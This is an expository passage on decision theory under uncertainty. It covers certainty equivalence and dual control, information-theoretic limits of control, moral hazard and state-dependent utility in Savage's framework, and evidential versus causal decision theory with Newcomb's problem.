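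Savage's theory handles this table without any change. The strength of the effect is a fixed fact that the agent's choice does not alter, and maximising expected utility gives −8. Only the division of labour between forecaster and controller fails. If the forecaster reported the mean effect, 1, the controller would choose −10. To get the controller to choose −8, the forecaster would have to report 1.25 instead, and would need to know the controller's loss function to choose that number.

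Central banks are particularly interested in this result because they can only estimate how much a change in interest rates will affect prices. According to *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, from the Bank of England, Brainard's advice is to work out what certainty equivalence recommends and "then do less". The economist Alan Blinder, a former central banker, called this principle "extremely wise", but *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that he admitted the result is not robust.

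Doing more is sometimes better. Suppose the state is either 4 or 16, with equal probability, and the action has an effect of 0.5 per unit when the state is 4 and 1.5 when it is 16. The average state is still 10 and the average effect is still 1, but the best action is now −10.4, because the action has a stronger effect when there is more to correct. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, likewise found that in its model of the economy, allowing for uncertainty made the best policy more active for most kinds of shock. The result depended on how uncertainty about the effect of policy compared with uncertainty about the economy's own dynamics. The difference was also small relative to how cautious most central banks are, so Brainard's argument can't by itself explain their caution.

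### Acting in order to learn

In the table above, an agent that knew the effect per unit could bring the state to 0 by choosing −20 or about −6.7. Knowing the effect would therefore be worth 20. But the agent may be able to learn it only by acting and seeing what happens. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied such problems in 1960 under the name "dual control". An action both moves the state and provides information about it, and the best action for one purpose may be a poor one for the other.

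In this example, an operator sets up a machine afresh every morning. On Monday its error before adjustment is 0, and on Tuesday it will be 10. Each unit of adjustment changes the error by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the effect is the same on both days. After each adjustment, noise adds an amount drawn uniformly from −2 to 2. The loss each day is the square of the final error. The noise adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the operator does, so we can leave that amount out.

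An operator who considers only Monday does nothing, since the machine is already on target. On Tuesday she still doesn't know the effect, so she chooses −8 and expects to lose 20. If she instead adjusts the machine by 2 on Monday, the error moves to 1 or 3, for an expected loss of 5. With the noise, she will observe a final error between −1 and 3 if the effect is weak, and between 1 and 5 if it is strong. Half the time the result falls outside the overlap, so she learns which effect she has and can cancel Tuesday's error exactly. Otherwise she learns nothing and again expects to lose 20. Her expected loss over the two days is 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, compared with 20 for leaving the machine alone on Monday. An adjustment of 1 or of 3 would give 16.25, because with 1 she would learn the effect less often and with 3 she would disturb the machine more.

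The house owner could buy a forecast without changing the house, but this operator has to move the machine off a good setting to learn anything. To solve her problem with Bellman's equation, we have to include her beliefs in the state, because Monday's adjustment is useful only for how it changes them. Those beliefs can vary continuously even when the machine has only two possible effects, so exact solutions are usually infeasible except in small examples.

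If no action can improve or worsen the agent's future estimates, the agent has no reason to experiment, and it seems natural that certainty equivalence should hold in exactly those cases. In 1974 the engineers Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published an influential theorem connecting the two properties for linear systems, which bears on when estimation and control can be separated. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) found a subtle error in the theorem and gave a counterexample in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*.

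### What a measurement can buy

How much does information help an agent to move a state? In 2000 the physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, gave an answer for agents that want to make the state more predictable. They measure unpredictability by entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and one that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47. Mutual information, I(X; C), is the average amount by which knowing the controller's setting C reduces the entropy of the state X. A controller that acts blind, without measuring the state, has zero mutual information with it. The bound is

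ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C),

where ΔH is the reduction in the state's entropy and ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind action could achieve. So a controller that gains 3 bits of information can beat the blind maximum by at most 3 bits.

Suppose the state is a single fair bit, which the controller can only flip or leave alone. If the controller acts blind, the bit is still fair afterwards, so ΔH_blind is 0. If it measures the bit, it gains 1 bit of information. It can then flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the result is always 0. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, the most the bound allows. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gains 0.53 bits of information and ends up with a 1 in 10% of cases, which reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits.

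The flip makes the bit predictable for everyone, but merely observing it would not. Touchette and Lloyd point out that a measurement reduces entropy only for those who know the outcome. For everyone else the bit is as unpredictable as before, just as one in five houses still burns when fires are only forecast.

The controller needs information here because neither available action maps both values of the bit to the same value. If it could also press a button that set the bit to 0, it could reduce the entropy by 1 bit without observing the bit. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an explanatory post on the theorem, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without responding to it, while the headphones have to detect the incoming sound to produce its inverse.

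A later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specifies that ΔH_blind is the best blind result from any starting distribution, which may differ from the one the controller actually faces. This follows from their proof, in which a measurement gives the controller a new distribution over states, and any action it then takes is a blind action from that distribution. The action can therefore reduce the remaining entropy by at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over the possible measurement results and adding the reduction from measuring gives the bound.

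One bit of information can improve a given situation by more than one bit without violating the theorem. Suppose a lock has one of two equally likely five-digit binary codes. The right guess resets the code to 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random choice from the other 31 codes. One bit of information is enough to guess right every time, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind guess is wrong half of the time and increases the entropy to about 3.5 bits, so the one bit of information makes a difference of 3.5 bits. The bound still holds because its baseline, ΔH_blind, also allows for other starting points. A blind guesser who started with a known code could keep the entropy at 0, so ΔH_blind is 0.

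A controller can also reduce entropy without achieving its goal. A bit that is always 1 is as predictable as one that is always 0, and a house that has certainly burnt down has less entropy than one that might burn down. Touchette and Lloyd note that some controllers should increase entropy, for example to mix things, and that others have different goals. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), the engineers Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions.

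### Extensions of the bound since 2024

Several physicists have refined the inequality for very small systems, where entropy is directly connected to heat. *Experimentally probing entropy reduction via iterative quantum information transfer* (2024) studies repeated quantum feedback by a controller that uses only its last few measurements. The information fed back, which may be less than the information gathered, limits the entropy reduction. *Thermodynamic optimization of finite-time feedback protocols for Markov jump systems* (2025) bounds how much information a controller can use in a limited time, given how far it can shift the system's probability distribution, so a controller may have more information than it has time to act on. *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation with Quantum Feedback* (2026) derives a limit of the same form for continuous quantum feedback, where the entropy reduction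 cannot exceed the mutual information that the feedback uses up.

The original theorem covers a single action, but most controllers have to keep working against disturbances. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that holding a noisy system steady requires information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if control stopped. One of their examples is a bit that flips at random at rate γ, which the controller wants to keep at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time. The minimum rate of information, in natural units, is

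(2ρ − 1) × γ × ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

The controller needs about 0.5 bits of information per average interval between random flips to keep the bit at 0 for 70% of the time, 2.5 bits for 90% and 6.5 bits for 99%. Perfect control would require information at an infinite rate. The controller that uses the least information sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong value by design. For a target of 70%, it does this at 0.43 times the rate of the random flips. A controller that flipped only wrong bits would use more information, because it would have to distinguish right from wrong more accurately than the target requires.

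Two other extensions from 2026 change the goal. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a post from a research fellowship at Dovetail Research, replaces low entropy with closeness to a chosen distribution of outcomes. In one of its examples, an agent has to go out suitably equipped for the weather, with an even chance of rain. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time must know something about the weather, but the original bound doesn't imply this. A blind agent can make the outcome perfectly predictable by always staying at home and failing, so the blind baseline is higher than anything the successful agent achieves. The new bound measures success against the goal and does imply that the successful agent has information, though a correction term weakens it. Later definitions of optimisation also measure progress towards a target.

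Harwood and colleagues consider rewards that accumulate over many steps, and ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about how its environment works. They start by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. In an environment with n states and m actions, learning which deterministic policy is best for a given reward then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, because there are mⁿ such policies and each is best in an equal share of the possible environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. A complete description of the same environment requires 360 separate probabilities, so an agent can act perfectly for one purpose while its policy contains very little of the information about how its actions move the state.

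## Moral hazard from 1961: betting on events one can influence

An insurance policy is a bet, and the policyholder can often influence whether it pays. In the earlier example of a house worth 100, a precaution costing 5 lowers the chance of fire from 0.20 to 0.05. An insurer that has seen only careful owners expects claims of 0.05 × 100 = 5 per house and charges 5 for full cover. A fully insured owner ends up with 95 whether or not the house burns, or 90 if they also pay for the precaution. The owner therefore stops taking the precaution, the chance of fire rises to 0.20, and the insurer faces expected claims of 20 on a premium of 5.

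Charging 20 doesn't solve the problem, because an owner who buys the policy ends up with 80, while an uninsured owner who takes the precaution can expect 90. Covering less of the loss works better. If the policy pays C after a fire, the owner still loses 100 − C, so the precaution is worth 0.15 × (100 − C). That exceeds its cost of 5 when C is below about 67. With cover of 60, the owner takes the precaution and the insurer expects claims of only 3. With cover well above 100, the owner would gain from a fire and might start one.

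Economists call it moral hazard when someone with a stake in an event can secretly change its probability. In 1961 the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze noticed that this also causes trouble for Savage's way of measuring beliefs. The insurer offers bets to make a profit and Savage's observer offers them only to learn what the agent believes, but either kind of bet gives the agent a reason to change the event's probability, as it did for the jockey who could hold her horse back. If the agent can do so in secret, her bets may not reveal her beliefs.

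### The best odds the agent can bring about

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a manager who bets on promotions. She has full control over whether her own employee is promoted, but can only influence the promotion of a colleague's employee. The chance of that promotion is 1/2 by default, and with a persuasive recommendation she can bring it anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. A third employee works for a manager she doesn't know, and she puts his chance at a fixed 1/2. An observer sees her bets but not her recommendations.

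In the simplest model, the value of a bet f is

V(f) = max over π in Π of Σ π(s) × u(f(s)).

Π is the set of probability distributions she can bring about over the states. "Bets" are Savage's acts, and "actions" are whatever else she does to change the odds. For each bet, she takes the action that maximises its expected utility, and between two bets she picks the one with the higher maximum. If Π contains a single distribution, this is Savage's formula. The model assumes that no action is more of a burden to her than another. It therefore doesn't cover the owner's precaution, but it fits a manager who finds it as easy to praise as to criticise.

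Suppose the manager values every dollar equally. When she holds a ticket that pays $100 if her colleague's employee gets the promotion, she praises him, and the ticket is worth 0.75 × $100 = $75 to her. When she holds one that pays $100 if he doesn't, she criticises him, and that ticket is also worth $75. An agent with one fixed probability p of the promotion would value the two tickets at $100p and $100(1 − p), which add up to $100. An observer who read the manager's prices as probabilities would think she gives both the promotion and its failure a chance of 0.75. But she hasn't made a mistake, because she would pay only $100 for the two tickets together, since she can't push the chance both ways at once.

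Replacing "max" with "min" in the formula gives a well-known theory that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 to explain choices like those in Ellsberg's experiments. Their agent cannot influence the events she bets on. She is unsure which distribution in Π is right, and judges each bet by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility.

| Agent | $100 if he gets it | $100 if he doesn't | Both tickets |
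|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the chance is 1/2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Can set the chance from 1/4 to 3/4 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Assumes the worst chance from 1/4 to 3/4 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

### What happens to Savage's axioms

One might expect P4, by which the choice of event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize, to fail here, since the manager's odds depend on what she stands to win. But a bet that pays x if event E happens and y if it doesn't has an expected utility of

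u(y) + π(E) × (u(x) − u(y)).

If x is the better prize, she wants E to be as likely as possible, whether x is worth one dollar more than the other prize or a thousand. So she always prefers to bet on the event with the highest attainable probability, and P4 holds.

The resulting order does not correspond to a probability, however. It ranks both the promotion of her colleague's employee and his failure to get it, at 3/4 each, above the promotion of the stranger's employee, at 1/2. The manager would rather bet on the case she can influence, whichever side she takes, which is the reverse of the common preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment.

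Under P3, learning that an event occurred doesn't change which consequences are better. This can fail when the agent controls the event. Suppose two bets on her own employee both pay $100 if he doesn't get the promotion. If he does, one pays $50 and the other pays nothing. She will refuse the promotion and collect $100 either way, so she is indifferent between the bets, even though she prefers $50 to nothing and could promote him. With her colleague's employee, she can't bring the chance of promotion below 1/4, so the same bets are worth $87.50 and $75, and she prefers the first, as P3 requires. Baccelli shows that P3 fails only where the agent can make an event either impossible or possible, and that the failure can turn a strict preference into indifference but can't reverse it.

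P2, the sure-thing principle, typically fails when an agent can influence the events she bets on, even if she can't fully control them. The bets in this table, taken from Baccelli, depend on the colleague's employee, whose chance the manager can set from 1/4 to 3/4, and the stranger's employee, whose chance is 1/2 whatever happens to the other. The last column gives each bet's value if the manager values every dollar equally.

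| Bet | Both get it | Only the stranger's gets it | Only the colleague's gets it | Neither gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 | 37.5 |
| g | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 | 35 |
| f′ | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 | 45 |
| g′ | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 | 57.5 |

The bets f and g pay the same if the stranger's employee doesn't get his promotion, and so do f′ and g′. By P2, someone who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′, but the manager prefers f to g and g′ to f′. When she makes her recommendation, she doesn't know what will happen to the stranger's employee, so the $100 in the fourth column gives her a strong reason to criticise her colleague's employee. Criticising him makes the $50 in f′ less likely and the $50 in g′ more likely. The payoffs that the two bets share affect her choice between them because they affect what she does, and they would make no difference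 to that choice if she had no influence.

### Influence or optimism

Her dislike of hedging is another sign of influence. Holding half of each $100 ticket pays $50 for certain and is worth $50 to her, less than the $75 she would give for either whole ticket. An agent who assumes the worst values each whole ticket at only $25, so she prefers the hedge.

Shiri Alon and Schmeidler had found axioms, stated entirely in terms of Savage's bets, for the agent who assumes the worst. One of these axioms is, roughly, that hedging between two equally good bets never hurts. Baccelli replaces it with the reverse, that hedging never helps, and obtains axioms for the agent who can influence events. The proof reverses the agent's preferences, so that the worst bet becomes the best. The reversed preferences satisfy Alon and Schmeidler's axioms, so a minimum of expected utilities represents them. Reversing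 the preferences again changes the minimum into a maximum.

So the manager behaves exactly like someone who likes uncertainty. Such a gambler might know only that an urn of 100 balls contains between 25 and 75 red ones, and assume whichever number is most favourable to each bet. He will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if a red ball is drawn, and $75 for a bet that returns $100 if one isn't. He can't change the contents of the urn, but you couldn't tell him apart from someone who can, however many of his bets you saw.

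### Whether Savage's framework applies

Many decision theorists hold that Savage's approach doesn't apply to such agents. The philosopher James Joyce wrote in 1999 that the framework makes sense only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on what the agent chooses. In a 2010 textbook, the economist Peter Wakker requires that the agent have no influence on events, and warns that his techniques don't apply directly when she does.

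Baccelli replies that this conflates Savage's framework with his theory. The framework consists only of states, payoffs and bets, and the theory adds the axioms. The manager violates the theory, but an observer can describe all of her bets within the framework and test whether they fit the maximum formula. Baccelli's proof relies on techniques that Wakker helped to develop.

This seems right as an account of what an observer can describe. But Joyce and Wakker are mainly concerned with how a person should decide, and there they have a good point. A table of bets has no rows for the things a manager might tell her colleague. To use the formula, she must already have worked out by some other means what each recommendation would achieve. The column-by-column comparison that failed for the fire table is valid if the rows are insurance policies instead of actions, because a policy that pays more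 in every state is better whatever the owner does about the wiring. But that table can't be used to decide whether to replace the wiring.

### Hidden actions and visible ones

Drèze's own model, which he set out most fully in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences* (1987), combines Savage's states with von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, so the prize of a bet can be a lottery ticket with known odds. In an earlier theory of this kind, by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, the agent doesn't care whether a lottery takes place before or after the state becomes known.

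The manager would care about when a coin is tossed to decide which of the two $100 tickets she will hold. If the toss comes first, she knows what to recommend, and the arrangement is worth 75 to her. If it comes after her colleague's decision, she has an even chance of winning whatever she recommended, so the arrangement is worth 50. Karni (2008) explains in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that Drèze allowed agents to prefer the earlier toss and took this preference to suggest that they believe they can influence the state. Drèze derived the maximum formula from this and other standard axioms, without needing to observe the agent's actions or even specify them.

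Baccelli objects that the lotteries take some probabilities for granted in a theory meant to derive probability from choice, and that they add events the agent by definition can't influence. At the other extreme are agents who can choose which event occurs. *Moral Hazard and Conditional Preferences* (Drèze and Rustichini, 1995) treats an existing theory of such agents as a special case of decision theory with moral hazard.

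The economist Edi Karni does without given probabilities, but assumes that an observer can see the agent's actions. In his model, which extends one he published in 2006, the agent may first receive a signal x, then chooses an action a and a bet b. An effect θ then occurs, and the bet pays b(θ). In one of his examples, the signal is a cholesterol test, the action is a diet, the effect is a heart attack or its absence, and the bet is a health insurance policy. The value of an action and a bet, given the signal, is

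Σ π(θ | x, a) × u(b(θ), θ) + v(a),

where v(a) is the direct cost or benefit of the action. For the owner with cover of 60, leaving the premium aside, taking the precaution scores 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 93, and not taking it scores 0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 100 = 92.

Karni must also identify, from choices alone, the bets that leave the agent equally well off whatever happens. In the house example, warning of a dry summer would make an uninsured owner more willing to pay for clearing the brush, but would make no difference to an owner whose policy fully compensates for a fire. So an observer can look for the policy under which news never changes how strongly the owner prefers one action to another. If the house has sentimental value, that policy will pay more than 100. For some effects there may be no such policy, because no sum of money would compensate for them.

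| Model | Observer sees the actions | Actions may differ in cost | Starts from given probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drèze | No | No | Yes |
| Karni | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baccelli | No | No | No |

Karni's assumption sets aside the practical difficulty of moral hazard, which is that an insurer usually can't check whether the owner has cleared the brush. Karni has answered that agents at least know which actions are open to them and how they rank combinations of actions and bets. Baccelli points out that this answer relies on introspection, whereas Karni's theory is supposed to rest on observed choices.

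Differences in cost matter just as much, because with hidden actions they can make P4 fail. Suppose that arranging her own employee's promotion takes effort the manager would pay $20 to avoid, and proportionally less if she only makes it more likely. For a prize of $100, she would rather bet on her own employee than on the stranger's, because $100 − $20 = $80 is more than $50. If the bet instead pays $50 if the employee gets the promotion and $40 if he doesn't, the extra $10 isn't worth the effort. A bet on her own employee is then worth $40 and one on the stranger's is worth $45, so her choice depends on the size of the prizes, which P4 rules out.

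The effort of influencing a state can also hide the influence completely. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) considers a bet that pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states and another that pays 2, 2 or 32. An agent who gives the states fixed probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and whose utility is money, values the bets the same as receiving 25 and 8 for certain. So does an agent who shifts the odds in her favour for each bet but values the money less because of the effort. For the first bet, her probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and her utility is the square root of the payoff. For the second, they are 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and her utility is the logarithm of the payoff. One can construct such an account for every bet, so an agent may satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be changing the odds, although it would be a remarkable coincidence if effort and influence cancelled this exactly.

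### When the value of money depends on the state

Bets can misrepresent a person's beliefs even when nobody can influence the outcome, because a prize may be worth more in some states than in others. Economists call this state-dependent utility. The best-known example is from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in a letter to Savage that Drèze later printed with his 1987 chapter as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. A man's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and money would not mean the same to him without her, so his bets on the operation may not show how likely he thinks she is to survive.

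Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr. Smith and makes him a surgeon, so that his wife has good reason to want his honest opinion. If the operation succeeds, a sum of money has a utility equal to its amount. If it fails, he might react in any of four ways:

- He becomes more cautious, and the utility of money is its square root. Suppose he gives failure a chance of 0.5, and compares a bet on it with a bet on an event of probability 0.1 that can happen only if the operation succeeds. For $100 he prefers the second bet, at 10 against 5. For $9 he prefers to bet on failure, at 1.5 against 0.9. This violates P4.
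- He gives up all worldly concerns and would rather have less money than more. This violates P3.
- He stops caring about money altogether. He satisfies every axiom, but since no bet on failure is worth anything to him, Savage's method assigns failure a probability of 0.
- He enjoys money half as much. Again he satisfies every axiom. If he thinks success and failure equally likely, a $100 ticket on success is worth 50 to him and one on failure is worth 25. Savage's method therefore gives success a probability of 2/3.

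In the last two cases, the problem can't be detected from his choices. A cash prize would have revealed the error about Jones and the convertible, but it doesn't help here because the problem lies in using cash. Savage's usual remedy, describing consequences as experiences, would require a constant act in which his wife is healthy even in the state where the operation kills her.

In general, one can multiply each state's probability by a positive weight and divide the utility of every prize in that state by the same weight. As long as the new probabilities add up to 1, the agent's ranking of bets doesn't change. Savage's probability is unique only if we assume that a given prize has the same utility in every state, and Karni stresses that no choice between bets can test this assumption.

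Even if both descriptions predict the same bets, which one is true matters to Mrs. Smith, who wants to know her chances. According to Karni, it can also matter to an insurer. An insurer that attributes the wrong pair of probabilities and utilities to a customer may predict the customer's present choices correctly but misjudge what the customer will prefer after new information arrives. It might then offer a policy that the customer accepts but that no longer gives them a reason to be careful.

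### Whether influence helps to reveal beliefs

Drèze and Karni both concluded that an agent's influence over events, which had seemed an obstacle to measuring her beliefs, could solve this second problem. If she can change the probabilities, any alternative description has to fit her behaviour under several distributions at once.

With two states and one fixed distribution of 1/2 and 1/2, the weights must satisfy w₁/2 + w₂/2 = 1. This has infinitely many solutions, such as 2/3 and 4/3, which change the probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. But the manager can give her colleague's employee a chance of either 3/4 or 1/4. The same two weights must now satisfy both

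3w₁/4 + w₂/4 = 1 and w₁/4 + 3w₂/4 = 1.

The only solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1, which leaves everything as it was. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a general version for finitely many distributions that rule out no state. No alternative description exists if the agent's behaviour involves as many linearly independent distributions as there are states (none is a weighted combination of the others). The proof assumes that the utility of a prize in a given state doesn't also depend on which bet the agent holds. Choices can't test this assumption, just as they can't test Savage's stronger one.

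Drèze concluded that an event has a precise subjective probability only if the agent chooses that probability. With Aldo Rustichini, he later added that the method works if and only if the agent believes she can influence the probability of every state, so it can't be used for the weather. Baccelli shows that such influence isn't always enough. For example, a job may go to an insider or to one of two outsiders. The manager can set the chance of an outside appointment anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, but the two outsiders always share it equally. She influences all three probabilities, yet her bets fit equally well with the belief that the second outsider is always three times as likely as the first, if money is worth twice as much to her when the first gets the job and two-thirds as much when the second does. Her bets don't reveal the odds between the two outsiders because she has no way to change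 those odds.

An agent's beliefs can also be identified when she has no influence over events. If she assumes the worst, she judges different bets by different distributions, and the same algebra can then rule out every alternative. So the beliefs are identifiable because several distributions affect her choices, whatever the reason.

Baccelli's deeper objection is that even when the method works, it doesn't identify what the manager thinks the chance of promotion would be if she said nothing. Her two $100 tickets show only that she can bring the chance of promotion as low as 1/4 and as high as 3/4. If she thought it would be 0.6 instead of 0.5 without her comment, all her bets would stay the same, because in this model she always gains most by going to one end of the range. The ends of the range are enough to predict what will happen once she holds a particular ticket, but someone who wants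 to borrow her judgment of the employee's prospects, as Mrs. Smith wants to borrow her husband's, needs her estimate of the chance if she said nothing. For the manager's own employee, that number may not exist, since his chance of promotion depends entirely on what she decides.

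## Jeffrey's theory of 1965 and the causal reply: probabilities that depend on the act

An observer who sees only the manager's bets has no record of her recommendations, and Savage's framework has no way to represent one. An agent in that framework has beliefs about states but not about its own acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, "I replace the wiring", "the house burns" and "I lose 100" are all propositions, and the agent assigns each a probability and a desirability (his word for utility).

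In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) gives a reason for treating states and consequences alike. Whether something counts as a state or a consequence depends on who is deciding. Rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true at will.

### Averaging over states given the act

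The desirability of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S),

where the sum is over the possible states S. P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on A, defined as P(A and S) / P(A). It measures how confident the agent is in S on the supposition that it does A. With "fire" and "no fire" as the states, the formula gives 90 for the precaution and 80 for going without, so the owner doesn't have to look for columns that the wiring can't affect. If the states don't depend on the act, and the value of a consequence doesn't depend on the state, the formula reduces to Savage's.

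In Jeffrey's own example of the nation deciding whether to arm, the formula gives the earlier scores of −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. War and peace have desirabilities too, whereas in Savage's theory a state has no value of its own. If the nation thinks it equally likely to arm or disarm, war has a desirability of about −56 and peace about 9. If it becomes certain that it will arm, these fall to −100 and 0, because any war or peace would now be between armed rivals. The desirability of arming stays at −10 however likely the nation thinks it is to arm.

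### What a ranking of propositions reveals

Savage inferred beliefs from a ranking of acts. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions instead, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out what can be inferred from that ranking. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) sets out Bolker's theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent ranks every proposition except the impossible one, that the ranking is transitive and continuous, and that every proposition can be divided further. For example, one of Savage's consequences is a refreshing swim with friends. This divides into swims with cramp and swims without, and the swims with cramp divide again according to whether the swimmer drowns. So there are no final consequences whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

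The theory has two further axioms. The first, averaging, applies when A and B can't both be true. If A is better than B, "A or B" ranks strictly between them, and if they are equally good, "A or B" is just as good. The second, impartiality, concerns a test for whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B both have desirability 0, C has desirability 60, and no two of them can be true together. If their probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, then "A or C" has a desirability of 30 and "B or C" only 20. The two would match if A and B were equally probable, and the axiom requires the test to give the same answer whatever C one uses, as long as C isn't as good as A and B. Broome concedes that this axiom is hard to motivate without assuming the expected utility theory it is meant to support, but thinks Savage's P4 has the same weakness.

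From these assumptions Bolker derived a probability P and a desirability V that reproduce the ranking, with

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

whenever A and B are incompatible. P is usually not unique, however. Suppose one person thinks sun and rain equally likely tomorrow and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. Another gives sun a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and rain a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. These two people can agree on the ranking of every proposition. To get from the first description to the second, one multiplies the probability of each proposition by 1 + V/2 and divides its desirability by the same number, which works as long as nothing is as bad as −2 on the first person's scale. Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation were misleading because of the same kind of trade between probability and utility.

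Savage could tell the two people apart by asking whether they would rather stake a prize on sun or on rain. He has more choices to work with because he requires the agent to rank all functions from states to consequences, even one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey never asks about such impossible gambles, and Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory. The disadvantage is that some probabilities are less definite. A proposition that would be neither good nor bad news has the same probability in every description. All probabilities are unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, which Savage's theory doesn't allow.

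### Evidence without influence

An act can raise the probability of a state in Jeffrey's sense without doing anything to bring it about. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes an example from the tobacco companies, which suggested that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Suppose that someone believes this and has the following utilities:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
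| Do not smoke | −10 | 0 |

Suppose also that she gives cancer a probability of 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't, because smoking is a sign of the gene. Jeffrey's formula then gives smoking −7 and not smoking −2, so by his theory she should not smoke. But she believes that smoking gives her 1 unit of pleasure and has no effect on whether she gets cancer. Like buying the lucky charm for the house, giving up smoking would not prevent the harm.

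The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains £1,000. An opaque box contains £1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor foresaw yesterday that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. If you are 95% confident that she predicted correctly, the evidential expected utility, which Jeffrey's formula gives, is 950,000 for taking only the opaque box and 51,000 for taking both. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets you £1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains.

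Broome gives an everyday example with the same structure. Someone who cares only about her own interests is deciding whether to join a union. If she joins, other people who think as she does will probably join too, and the union will win better conditions. But she would get those conditions even if she didn't join and pay dues, and her joining doesn't cause anyone else to join.

### Counting only what the act brings about

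The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that Jeffrey's theory recommends "managing the news" about matters the agent can't control. He and others developed causal decision theory, which keeps the idea of probabilities that depend on the act but interprets them differently. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, an article first published in 1978, have the agent ask what would happen if it performed each act. Causal expected utility is then

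U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, O would result) × V(O),

summed over the possible outcomes O. Suppose the gene always causes cancer, nothing else does, and the smoker thinks she has an even chance of carrying it. If she smoked, she would get cancer just in case she has the gene, and the same is true if she didn't smoke. Smoking scores 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and not smoking scores −5. Any other probability for the gene would also leave smoking ahead by 1. For new wiring, which really does prevent fires, the causal and evidential formulas agree on 90 and 80.

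This formula can fail when the outcome depends on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both get a probability of 0, so the formula gives this guaranteed loss a value of 0, the same as refusing the bet.

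Lewis avoided the problem by averaging over what he called dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis K describes how everything the agent cares about depends on its present act, and K may specify chances instead of definite results. The formula becomes

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K).

The bet now scores −99.50, because K gives each loss a chance of one half. The agent can't affect which K is true, so Lewis's version again uses a fixed state, though this state describes what each act would cause. Broome counts Savage's theory as the leading example of a causal decision theory.

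James Joyce's 1999 version starts from complete possible worlds. To evaluate an act, one moves each world's probability to the worlds that might have been actual if the agent had performed the act. Suppose new wiring would prevent three-quarters of the fires that happen with old wiring and would cause none. The worlds with old wiring and a fire have a total probability of 0.20. Three-quarters of that moves to worlds with new wiring and no fire, which leaves a 0.05 chance of fire. In the smoking case, the probability of a world with cancer always moves to another world with cancer.

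Gallow shows that each of these theories generalises the one before it and that, under fairly mild assumptions, they agree whenever there is a fact about what each act would lead to.

### The evidential reply

Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, which is no reason to buy a business-class ticket. The book also sets an exercise that I think poses a problem for the evidential side.

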